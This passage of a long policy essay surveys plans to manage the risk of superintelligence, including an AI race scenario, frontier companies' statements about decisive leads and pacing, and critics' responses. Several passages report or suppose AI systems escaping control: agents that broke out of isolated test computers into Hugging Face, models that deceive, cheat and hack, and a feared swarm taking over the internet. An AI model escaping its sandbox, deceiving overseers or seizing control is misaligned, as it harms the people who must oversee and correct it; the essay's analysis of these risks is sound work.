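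Kokotajlo imagined a billion AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed, which would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in a year. Yudkowsky's fifty uploads would do half a million. But each upload would live through 10,000 years in that time and each AI through only a hundred, so the AIs would be better at problems that many researchers can divide up and worse at ones where each idea depends on the last. Kokotajlo thought a few years of this might be enough, but doubted that human researchers alone could do it in ten.

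In the scenario, the acute risk period ends in about 2040, when the two governments are satisfied that their AIs are aligned and give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy, but if a leader tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI refuses. This is close to the Sysop that Yudkowsky described in 2001, except that two governments would agree to switch it on after about a decade of precautions.

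The writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thought the plan would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world both adopts the plan and survives it. His overall view was that people would not solve the problems in time.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to train a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted a law against sharing such discoveries and wanted Chinese and American officials placed in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the method and could secretly use it, and asked what would make them keep to the deal after that. Kokotajlo's team preferred to slow research down without forbidding people to talk about it.

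Another reader, who had worked on the scenario, wanted to sharply limit the supply of chips but let slow research into algorithms continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The scenario includes Plan S, a much longer halt, which its writers said might even be better than Plan A. A commenter asked why Plan S left out making people more intelligent, which MIRI considers the main use for a long halt. One of the writers answered that more intelligent people might just build superintelligence faster. The writer also thought that raising everybody's intelligence that much would take at least thirty years.

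| Plan | What ends the acute risk period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A company hands alignment research to its AIs | Nothing in the plan itself, so governments or the AIs have to find a way | The company, then increasingly its AIs |
| Plan A | The deal holds off the danger until aligned AIs take over the final safeguards, in about 2040 | The American and Chinese governments, then partly the AIs |
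| Plan S | A halt long enough for people to become much better prepared | The governments that enforce the halt |

A reader of the project's blog thought the plan's politics were unrealistic for a different reason. The reader argued that a government convinced that superintelligence was coming would be unlikely to leave it to private companies, and that American law already offers ways to take them over. The government would then control the most advanced AI by itself, and outsiders would have to judge its intentions just as they would a company's.

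### November 2026

Plan A assumes that governments have several years to negotiate and prepare. In November 2026, a report by the evaluation organisation METR on AI's growing ability to do AI research led many people to expect less time. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) reported that Christiano now thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

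In 2022, Christiano called AI-enabled pivotal acts misguided and expected that many modest uses of AI would together reduce the danger. A pause is more drastic than anything he listed then, but it doesn't need a powerful AI or a single winner, so he can support it without dropping his objections to pivotal acts.

Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance that an AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. But he hadn't seen a plan under which things would probably go well if superintelligence arrived that year, and he thought a plan that worked only if it arrived that year would be just as bad.

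If Christiano is right, Plan A may be too slow. Alexander estimated that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop, so a takeover could come first. In the scenario, governments save some time by starting with a crude deal and improving it later. Mowshowitz also mentioned that the companies might limit the pace together, which wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. Without inspectors, though, each company would have to trust what its competitors said they were training, and any company that refused to join could carry on.

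## What frontier AI companies have said about decisive leads, 2015–2026

In April 2022, Critch was relieved that the leading AI companies didn't seem to agree that the first group with an AGI should shut down all the others. Whether he was right depends on what a company has to believe to count as agreeing. It may want to be ahead of its competitors, it may be willing to slow down for safety while it is still ahead, or it may intend to use its lead to stop other people from building dangerous AI. Only stopping others would be a pivotal act. A company could hurry to get ahead without thinking about stopping anybody, and plenty of people have promised to slow down when they weren't ahead.

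Public statements are weak evidence of what a company would do with an AGI, since hardly any company would announce a plan to attack competitors. Private messages are better evidence, and a lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's public.

### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

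OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 launch announcement that the world would need a leading research institution that cared more about a good outcome for everybody than about its own interests. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever told his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that if takeoff was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. For much the same reason, MIRI's 2017 plan required the leading project to be able to keep its research unpublished.

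By September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a new company that could raise more money, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, but they thought it would be a bad idea to choose a structure that let Musk become a dictator if he wanted to. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI connected to his political goals. The negotiations failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

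Sutskever and Brockman assumed that AGI could give its owner something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. They wanted to build it before DeepMind did, and hoped that the company's voting rules would keep any one person from abusing it. Their email doesn't propose using an AGI against DeepMind. This gives Critch some support, although the parties to a lawsuit choose which emails to submit to the court, so the released ones may not be typical.

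### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

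Keeping OpenAI's promise would be almost the reverse of a pivotal act, because the company that is behind would shut down its own project. If two companies' AGIs would each carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, such a promise raises humanity's chance of surviving from 81% to 90% without anyone attacking a rival. But it would not stop a third company that had made no such commitment. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether its rival was safety-conscious enough, when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

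In February 2023, Altman still cited the promise in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the things that kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. He also wrote that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He listed "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" alongside misaligned AGI as something that could do grievous harm to the world, but didn't discuss what a democratic government or a company might do with such a lead.

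OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact. But the clause isn't in the new principles that Altman published that April. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote instead that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he didn't mention the clause. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compared the two documents and found that the emphasis had moved from safety and long-term risk towards economic questions.

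The new wording is vaguer about what OpenAI would do and more realistic about why. In 2018, people could imagine one careful project getting well ahead of the others. By 2026, several leading companies were close together, and many people thought the two-year trigger had been met. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI hasn't stopped competing with any of them.

### Why Anthropic wants to be in front

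A group of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it builds AI despite its worries because some safety methods only work on large models and some dangers only appear in them, so researchers who want to study either need to be at or near the frontier. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, was blunter in *The Checklist* (2024), a plan for what the company would have to get right. He listed "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities" among its first tasks, because a botched training run or a missed breakthrough would leave it without the means to do its safety work.

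In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Of Anthropic's early claims, this comes closest to describing a decisive lead, but it was part of a fundraising pitch and concerned a commercial lead over other companies, not the power to dominate the world.

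It also looks doubtful as a forecast. In early 2025, Amodei himself told Schneider in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that China now had one such company too. The subsequent cycles have only just begun, so the forecast could still come true, but so far the field has become more crowded.

The *Core Views* also described what Anthropic would do if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible. It would collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone, including Anthropic, from building dangerous AI. It would rely mainly on persuasion. Critch had proposed much the same role for companies a year earlier.

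### A lead for democracies

From 2024, Amodei wrote more about countries than about companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. They would secure their supply chains, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from their adversaries. They would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer its benefits to any country that supported the coalition. He hoped the holdouts would eventually give up competing. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

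In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This is Bostrom's argument from *Superintelligence* about how a leader pulls away, applied to a group of countries.

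Anthropic has held this position since. That same month, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration in the *Wall Street Journal* to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". After the Paris AI summit in February, Anthropic complained that the organisers had paid too little attention to the need for democracies to stay ahead. In December, Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy for the company, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In a 2026 paper comparing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that America and its allies were already so strong that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

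Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, tried to set limits on what a democracy should do with its lead. By "powerful AI" he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought democracies should use AI for defence in every way that wouldn't make them more like their adversaries, and could use it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" (quoted in The Decoder). He was more hesitant about autonomous weapons, because they could leave too few people with their "fingers on the button". He counted AI companies among those who might seize power, and admitted that this was awkward to write as the head of one.

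Amodei also criticised people who think that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, saying that in practice this attitude leads to a backlash. Critch had made a similar complaint about people who planned pivotal acts. Amodei wanted governments to begin with limited rules, though he saw a decent chance that stronger evidence of danger would one day justify much more.

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic". Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the people gaining power remain accountable, and whether they act openly. A secret plan to melt competitors' GPUs would fail all three tests, while a chip embargo enacted by an elected legislature would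 presumably pass.

If the training works, Anthropic's model would refuse to help a team at the company carry out a pivotal act, and the team would lose its best tool. The rule is one of the few company commitments that would hinder a would-be dictator as well as reassure everybody else. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it could also train another model without the rule, and outsiders would need some way to check that it hadn't.

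### How much time a lead can buy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described export controls as a way to give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. This was the clearest statement yet from a company's chief executive about using a lead for safety, but he meant a lead over autocracies. Anthropic was becoming less willing to slow down by itself, and in February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

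By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

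He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what could be verified.

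Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because people would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so there was plenty to study. He believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

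No company has a lead that long. However much a leading company slows down, the time it can gain for safety work before its rival catches up equals the length of its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead and slows to half speed. Its rival catches up after a year, by which time the leader has made six months of progress, so it has gained six months. If it slows to a quarter of full speed, the rival catches up after eight months and the leader has made two months of progress, so it has again gained six months.

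This changes if something slows the rival. If the lead is *L*, and the leader and its rival move at fractions *f* and *r* of full speed, the leader gains *L*(1 − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). For example, a leader with a six-month lead gains a year if it moves at half speed and its rival moves at three-quarters speed. If the rival is no faster than the leader, it never catches up.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States. If that estimate is still roughly right, Amodei's year or two depends on export controls, a deal with China, or both. Export controls don't hold back American competitors, so his plan also requires companies in democracies to slow down together. The model leaves out theft and copying, which would shorten the lead.

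In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sketched a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that it had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

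### Limits that every lab would keep

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

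Altman and Brockman argued that alignment wouldn't be enough, because even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future, as quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, and they thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. This went further than the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI was prepared to let a careful project finish first. OpenAI now wanted nobody to go past a certain point, however careful they were.

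Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already proposed that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that no lab cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

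He also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* admitting that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kokotajlo thanked him and said it was more than Anthropic had done.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with its equivalent figures, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. Much of a model's ability comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing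 code. A lab could therefore stay under the limit and keep making its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan listed three drawbacks in all and wrote that a complete system for pacing would need to make up for them.

A ceiling would shrink the leader's advantage, while a speed limit that slows everyone equally would keep them in the same order. If the leader reaches the ceiling six months before anyone else and needs four months to meet the safety conditions, its lead shrinks to two months, assuming its rival has already met them when it arrives. Amodei, whose company was ahead by most accounts, hoped for a slowdown that would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. OpenAI, which was behind by the same accounts, proposed a ceiling. That may be a coincidence, and Anthropic's offer to collaborate suggests that it doesn't object to ceilings in principle,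 but competitors will notice which companies each rule favours.

OpenAI has asked governments for shared standards covering when development should slow or stop, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. Neither company has proposed to enforce its limits on the other.

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind has published less than its rivals about who should be ahead. Its April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deals mostly with people misusing AI and with AI that pursues the wrong goals. The paper sets aside "structural risks", which come from the way many people and organisations interact and aren't any one party's fault. A race between companies is a clear example, so the paper doesn't discuss what a leading lab should do about the others. It also assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly, while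 a sudden jump is the easiest way for one lab to get a decisive lead.

In 2022, Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast that when AI came close to AGI, it might be best to pause work on performance and have leading scientists and mathematicians examine the systems in detail. He has talked about using a lead this way for about as long as any chief executive has. In early 2025, he proposed an international research project for the last steps to AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He also proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects, and something like a technical United Nations to supervise both. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so.

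The monitoring body, which would belong to governments, would stop the second project. But somebody would have to deal with a country that refused to let the monitors in, a weakness that Scher and colleagues tried to address in their draft treaty.

Safe Superintelligence looks most like the single careful project in MIRI's 2017 plan. Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company planned to sell nothing until it had built one, so that commercial pressure couldn't rush its work, and to improve its AI "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

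The statement doesn't cover what to do afterwards if other companies continue their own projects, which was the main concern of MIRI's plan. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. He expected companies to become more frightened of AI as it grew stronger, and to cooperate more on safety. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he didn't know how. OpenAI proposed something similar a year later.

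### The answers compared

| Company | Does it want a lead? | Would it spend a lead on safety? | Would it use a lead to stop others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, it says it must be at the cutting edge (2018) | It promised to give up the race to a safer project (2018) and now offers to wait at shared limits (2026) | It has published no such plan, and wants limits that every leading lab accepts (2026) |
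| Anthropic | Yes, for itself (2023) and for democracies (2024) | Yes, if competitors also slow down or export controls hold them back (2026) | Not by itself, but it wants democracies to deny China chips and gain military superiority (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | It wants to build AGI but has said little about being first | Hassabis has suggested a pause near AGI (2022) and would probably support one that everybody joined (2026) | No, Hassabis wants an international body to monitor unsafe projects (2025) |
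| Safe Superintelligence | It wants to go straight to superintelligence, as fast as it safely can (2024) | It promises to keep safety ahead of ability (2024) | It hasn't said |

### Was Critch right about the companies?

The record supports the narrow version of Critch's claim. None of these companies has publicly endorsed using an AGI to shut down its competitors, and the founders' emails show that they feared somebody else would hold that kind of power. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also showing outsiders how capable their systems had become and asking governments to regulate everybody, which is roughly what Critch had asked companies to do. They started much later than he had hoped, after agents had already broken out of one company's tests.

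The evidence is weaker on what a company would do if it suddenly found itself far ahead. Scott Alexander's norm that good people in this position should act doesn't require anyone to plan for it. All four companies have described what they would do while several labs are close together, but none has described what it would do with an AGI if its nearest rival were two years behind and careless, which is the situation the pivotal act was meant for.

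Sceptics think the entente is a softer pivotal act, and the comparison is fair in several respects. In both, one side gets ahead, uses AI to become too strong to challenge, and ends the contest on its own terms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) name Altman and Amodei among the industry leaders who want democracies to get to AGI first. Using Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, they point out that a country that expects an adversary to gain one has a reason to start a war first, especially if the adversary can't credibly promise not to use it. Critch had made the same argument about competing companies, which, unlike countries, don't have armies.

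Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so racing is always the better choice. But racing also makes a catastrophe more likely for the country that does it. If this reduces what a racing country gets by 1.5, racing against a country that holds back yields 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. Against a country that races, racing is still better, because it yields 0.5 and holding back yields nothing. Each country should then do whatever it expects the other to do. They think it implausible that an opponent is certain to race, and argue that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

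So their disagreement with Amodei is largely about how China would behave. If the Chinese government will build powerful AI as fast as it can whatever anyone else does, the entente makes sense. If it would slow down for a country that offered to do the same, years of talk about winning may have helped to cause the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives spread the idea that America had to beat China. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, for example, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Transformer also noted that the idea benefits the people who spread it.

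The entente also has a different purpose from a pivotal act. It would prevent an autocracy from dominating the world, but a careless company inside the coalition could still build an AI that kills everyone. Even if the entente worked perfectly, the acute risk period would continue until somebody restrained the democracies' own companies. Amodei's 2024 essay didn't cover restraining them, but his 2026 essays do, so the later plan is closer to a complete answer to MIRI's problem. It is also more coercive overall, because countries outside the coalition would face both a military they couldn't match and rules they hadn't helped to write. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, the power to restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body that works with the United Nations and isn't confined to one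 coalition.

Amodei replies that Anthropic is trying to set an example. He wrote in his November essay that the "Race to the Top", his name for competition over safety, means adopting good practices so that recruits and customers come to expect them everywhere, rather than hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Anthropic tells people who accept its job offers to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and he has found that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

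The third step of his plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China, and he has welcomed the incident hotline that the United States and China set up in September. He wants to negotiate while ahead. For this to work, the other side has to believe that the lead is only for negotiating, even though he has also written that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

Some critics think Amodei is the wrong person to make the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition worsened the dangers, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted the same suspicion in June, when Amodei asked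 for mandatory tests of the most advanced models.

That objection is strongest against voluntary pacing, which would let the leading companies choose the speed and perhaps agree not to compete. It is weaker against the plan Amodei now supports, because a legislature would write the rules and outside evaluators would work in Anthropic's offices. The companies have in effect left governments to decide what to do about a developer that refuses to slow down, which is the hardest part of the problem, although those governments had mostly been urging them to move faster.

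## How journalists, critics and governments received the idea, 2022–2026

Few people outside AI safety have come across the term "pivotal act". Journalists and politicians mostly met the idea behind it, that somebody has to stop everyone from building a dangerous AI, through Yudkowsky's *Time* article of March 2023 and his book with Soares in September 2025. By then he wanted governments to do this through a treaty, enforced with air strikes if necessary. Journalists seldom mentioned the earlier plan, in which a small team would do it with an AGI.

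### A question at the White House

On 30 March 2023, the day after *Time* published the article, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House press briefing. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to principles that the administration had published the previous October. Doocy then told her that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good.

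The reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre told Doocy his delivery was "quite something", referred to a "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange, and thanked him for the drama.

The White House had heard Yudkowsky's prediction but very little of his proposal. Doocy did not mention caps on computing power or what would happen to a country that ignored them. He also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported more, including Yudkowsky's demand that the moratorium be "indefinite and worldwide". Critch had wanted companies to show officials what their systems could do, but these officials got a frightening quotation without a demonstration, and it was easy to laugh off.

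Other outlets focused on the air strikes. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quoted the passage about accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange. It considered the United States and China, which were both racing to develop AI, and pointed out that either would start a war by bombing the other's data centres. Yudkowsky had been writing about strikes on countries outside an agreement, so neither power would have been a target if both had signed. But he gave no reason to expect both to sign, and if one refused, his proposal would lead to the war Vice described.

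### The book and its reviewers

The book reached many more people. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that it was an instant bestseller, that its admirers included both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

The *New York Times* profiled Yudkowsky just before his book was published, in a piece that DT Next's *DoomsdAI* reprinted. The interviewer put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 10%, and disagreed with Yudkowsky about bombing data centres in countries that broke an agreement. He thought there was "essentially no chance" of stopping AI through treaties and strict controls on chips, barring "some obvious catastrophe". He argued that the Trump administration wanted to speed AI up, that "doomer" had become an insult in Washington, and that even under another president hundreds of millions of people would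 be using chatbots daily and seeing no clear sign that the end was near. Yudkowsky told him he would call the book a success only if it helped to bring about an effective treaty.

Reviewers disagreed even about what the book proposed. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review for the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) thought the publisher had made Yudkowsky respectable by leaving out his more extreme views, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". Yudkowsky had never proposed nuclear strikes on data centres, and the book accepts conventional ones as a last resort. The *WIRED* reviewer listed the bombing of data centres among the book's proposals.

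*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected to the halt itself. It called the book an "extreme proposal" to outlaw promising progress and complained that its extraordinary claim rested on a chain of thought experiments. *The Spectator Australia*'s *The end is nigh* (2025) ran under a line that mentioned "bad geopolitical assessment". The *Guardian*'s reviewer was more sympathetic, concluding that everyone with an interest in the future had a duty to read the book, in a passage reposted by the blogger Currier.

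Detailed reports may have reached a wider audience in Washington than writing about pivotal acts. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) observed that short statements and open letters are easier to dismiss than a long report with data and appendices, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Vice President Vance had read. That scenario describes a race among companies and governments and does not rely on the concept of a pivotal act.

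### Whom the halt is for

The philosopher Émile Torres once belonged to the movement Yudkowsky helped start and is now among its harshest critics. With Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs an independent AI research institute, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that the wish to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They wrote that people pursuing AGI talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety procedures.

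Gebru and Torres's proposal is nearly the opposite of the task-directed AGI in MIRI's 2017 plan, though the two may sound alike. MIRI imagined a machine with general intelligence that would take limited orders, whereas Gebru and Torres want the machine's abilities to be limited. In Yudkowsky's view, such a machine would be too weak to stop anybody else from building dangerous AGI.

Torres applied the argument to the book in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published by Truthdig in October 2025. Torres agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that people should stop trying to build one, but disagreed about why they should stop. MIRI had written in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and Torres thought the book kept this from its readers. Torres also argued that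 Yudkowsky counts future digital beings as part of humanity, so our species could disappear without his calling it extinction. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared for one another and enjoyed life, but added that this was not the choice people faced.

Torres has found a gap in the definition of a pivotal act, because people who agree on every fact can disagree about which differences a billion years from now would be positive. Yudkowsky might see a future in which uploaded minds have replaced biological humans as a triumph, while Torres might see it as a catastrophe.

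Torres's charge that MIRI conceals its eventual wish for superintelligence is weaker. Torres's main evidence for that wish is a document MIRI published, and MIRI's draft treaty sets out conditions for ending the halt. Someone who read only Yudkowsky and Soares's book could still miss it. The magazine Arc also dislikes their transhumanism but took their warning seriously. Its review repeated Torres's point that Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence might one day be feasible, and said they wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier research.

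Ozy Brennan had already answered Torres's broader theory in Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan granted that the label helps outsiders, who may read Yudkowsky without knowing about transhumanism. But Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, and many people don't. For example, someone can support a halt to AI development because they want their children to survive.

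Torres wants the ban to be permanent, and argues that controlling a constantly self-rewriting system forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. This argument is stronger against a sovereign AI meant to run the future than against an AGI that does one job and is then switched off, since the makers of the latter need it to stay safe only until it has finished. Yudkowsky hesitated to call the joker in his deck of cards good, because it rules out good superintelligence along with bad. Torres doesn't believe in good superintelligence and would gladly play the joker. MIRI and Torres could support the same treaty for several decades, but they would disagree when somebody proposed to end it.

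### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the premise that AI posed an emergency. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly. It distinguished how intelligent a system is from how much power people give it. In their view, companies will not trust an AI with important work until it has been reliable at less important work, so a badly behaved system should fail somewhere harmless first.

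Narayanan and Kapoor opposed non-proliferation, meaning restrictions on who can build or possess powerful AI. They doubted that governments could enforce it, since the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. If governments did succeed, they thought, a few companies would control the technology, and a flaw in one company's model would affect everybody who depended on it. They preferred resilience, meaning stronger defences at the point where harm would occur. Against AI-written phishing, for example, they would improve email filters rather than try to stop models from writing emails. They thought resilience would help whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology, whereas drastic restrictions would do harm if it did.

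MIRI agrees with them that falling costs will make controls on chips ineffective, and therefore wants to ban the research that lowers those costs. The two sides draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about the worst a badly behaved AI could do. If it can only cause an expensive accident, people can repair the damage and improve their defences, which they could not do after extinction.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. In April, after discovering how well its Mythos model could hack, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to get ahead of a crisis in computer security. This is resilience in almost exactly Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But AI had made it much faster to find flaws than to fix them. By November, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had only reported to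 the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* in *Infosecurity Magazine*.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They were taking a test on computers that were supposed to be isolated, and nobody had given them important work, so they had not gone through the slow process of earning trust that might have exposed the problem. But Hugging Face survived, nobody is known to have suffered lasting harm, and outside investigators could work out what had happened.

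### Alignment as a Manhattan Project

The 2017 plan needed one well-run project to align an AGI before its competitors built theirs, much as the Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany. Friederich and Dung, two philosophers, examined this picture in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They listed five assumptions that people often make about alignment:

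- it is either solved or not
- it is a single natural kind of thing
- it is mainly a technical and scientific problem
- people can realistically achieve it
- there is a clear way to tell when they have

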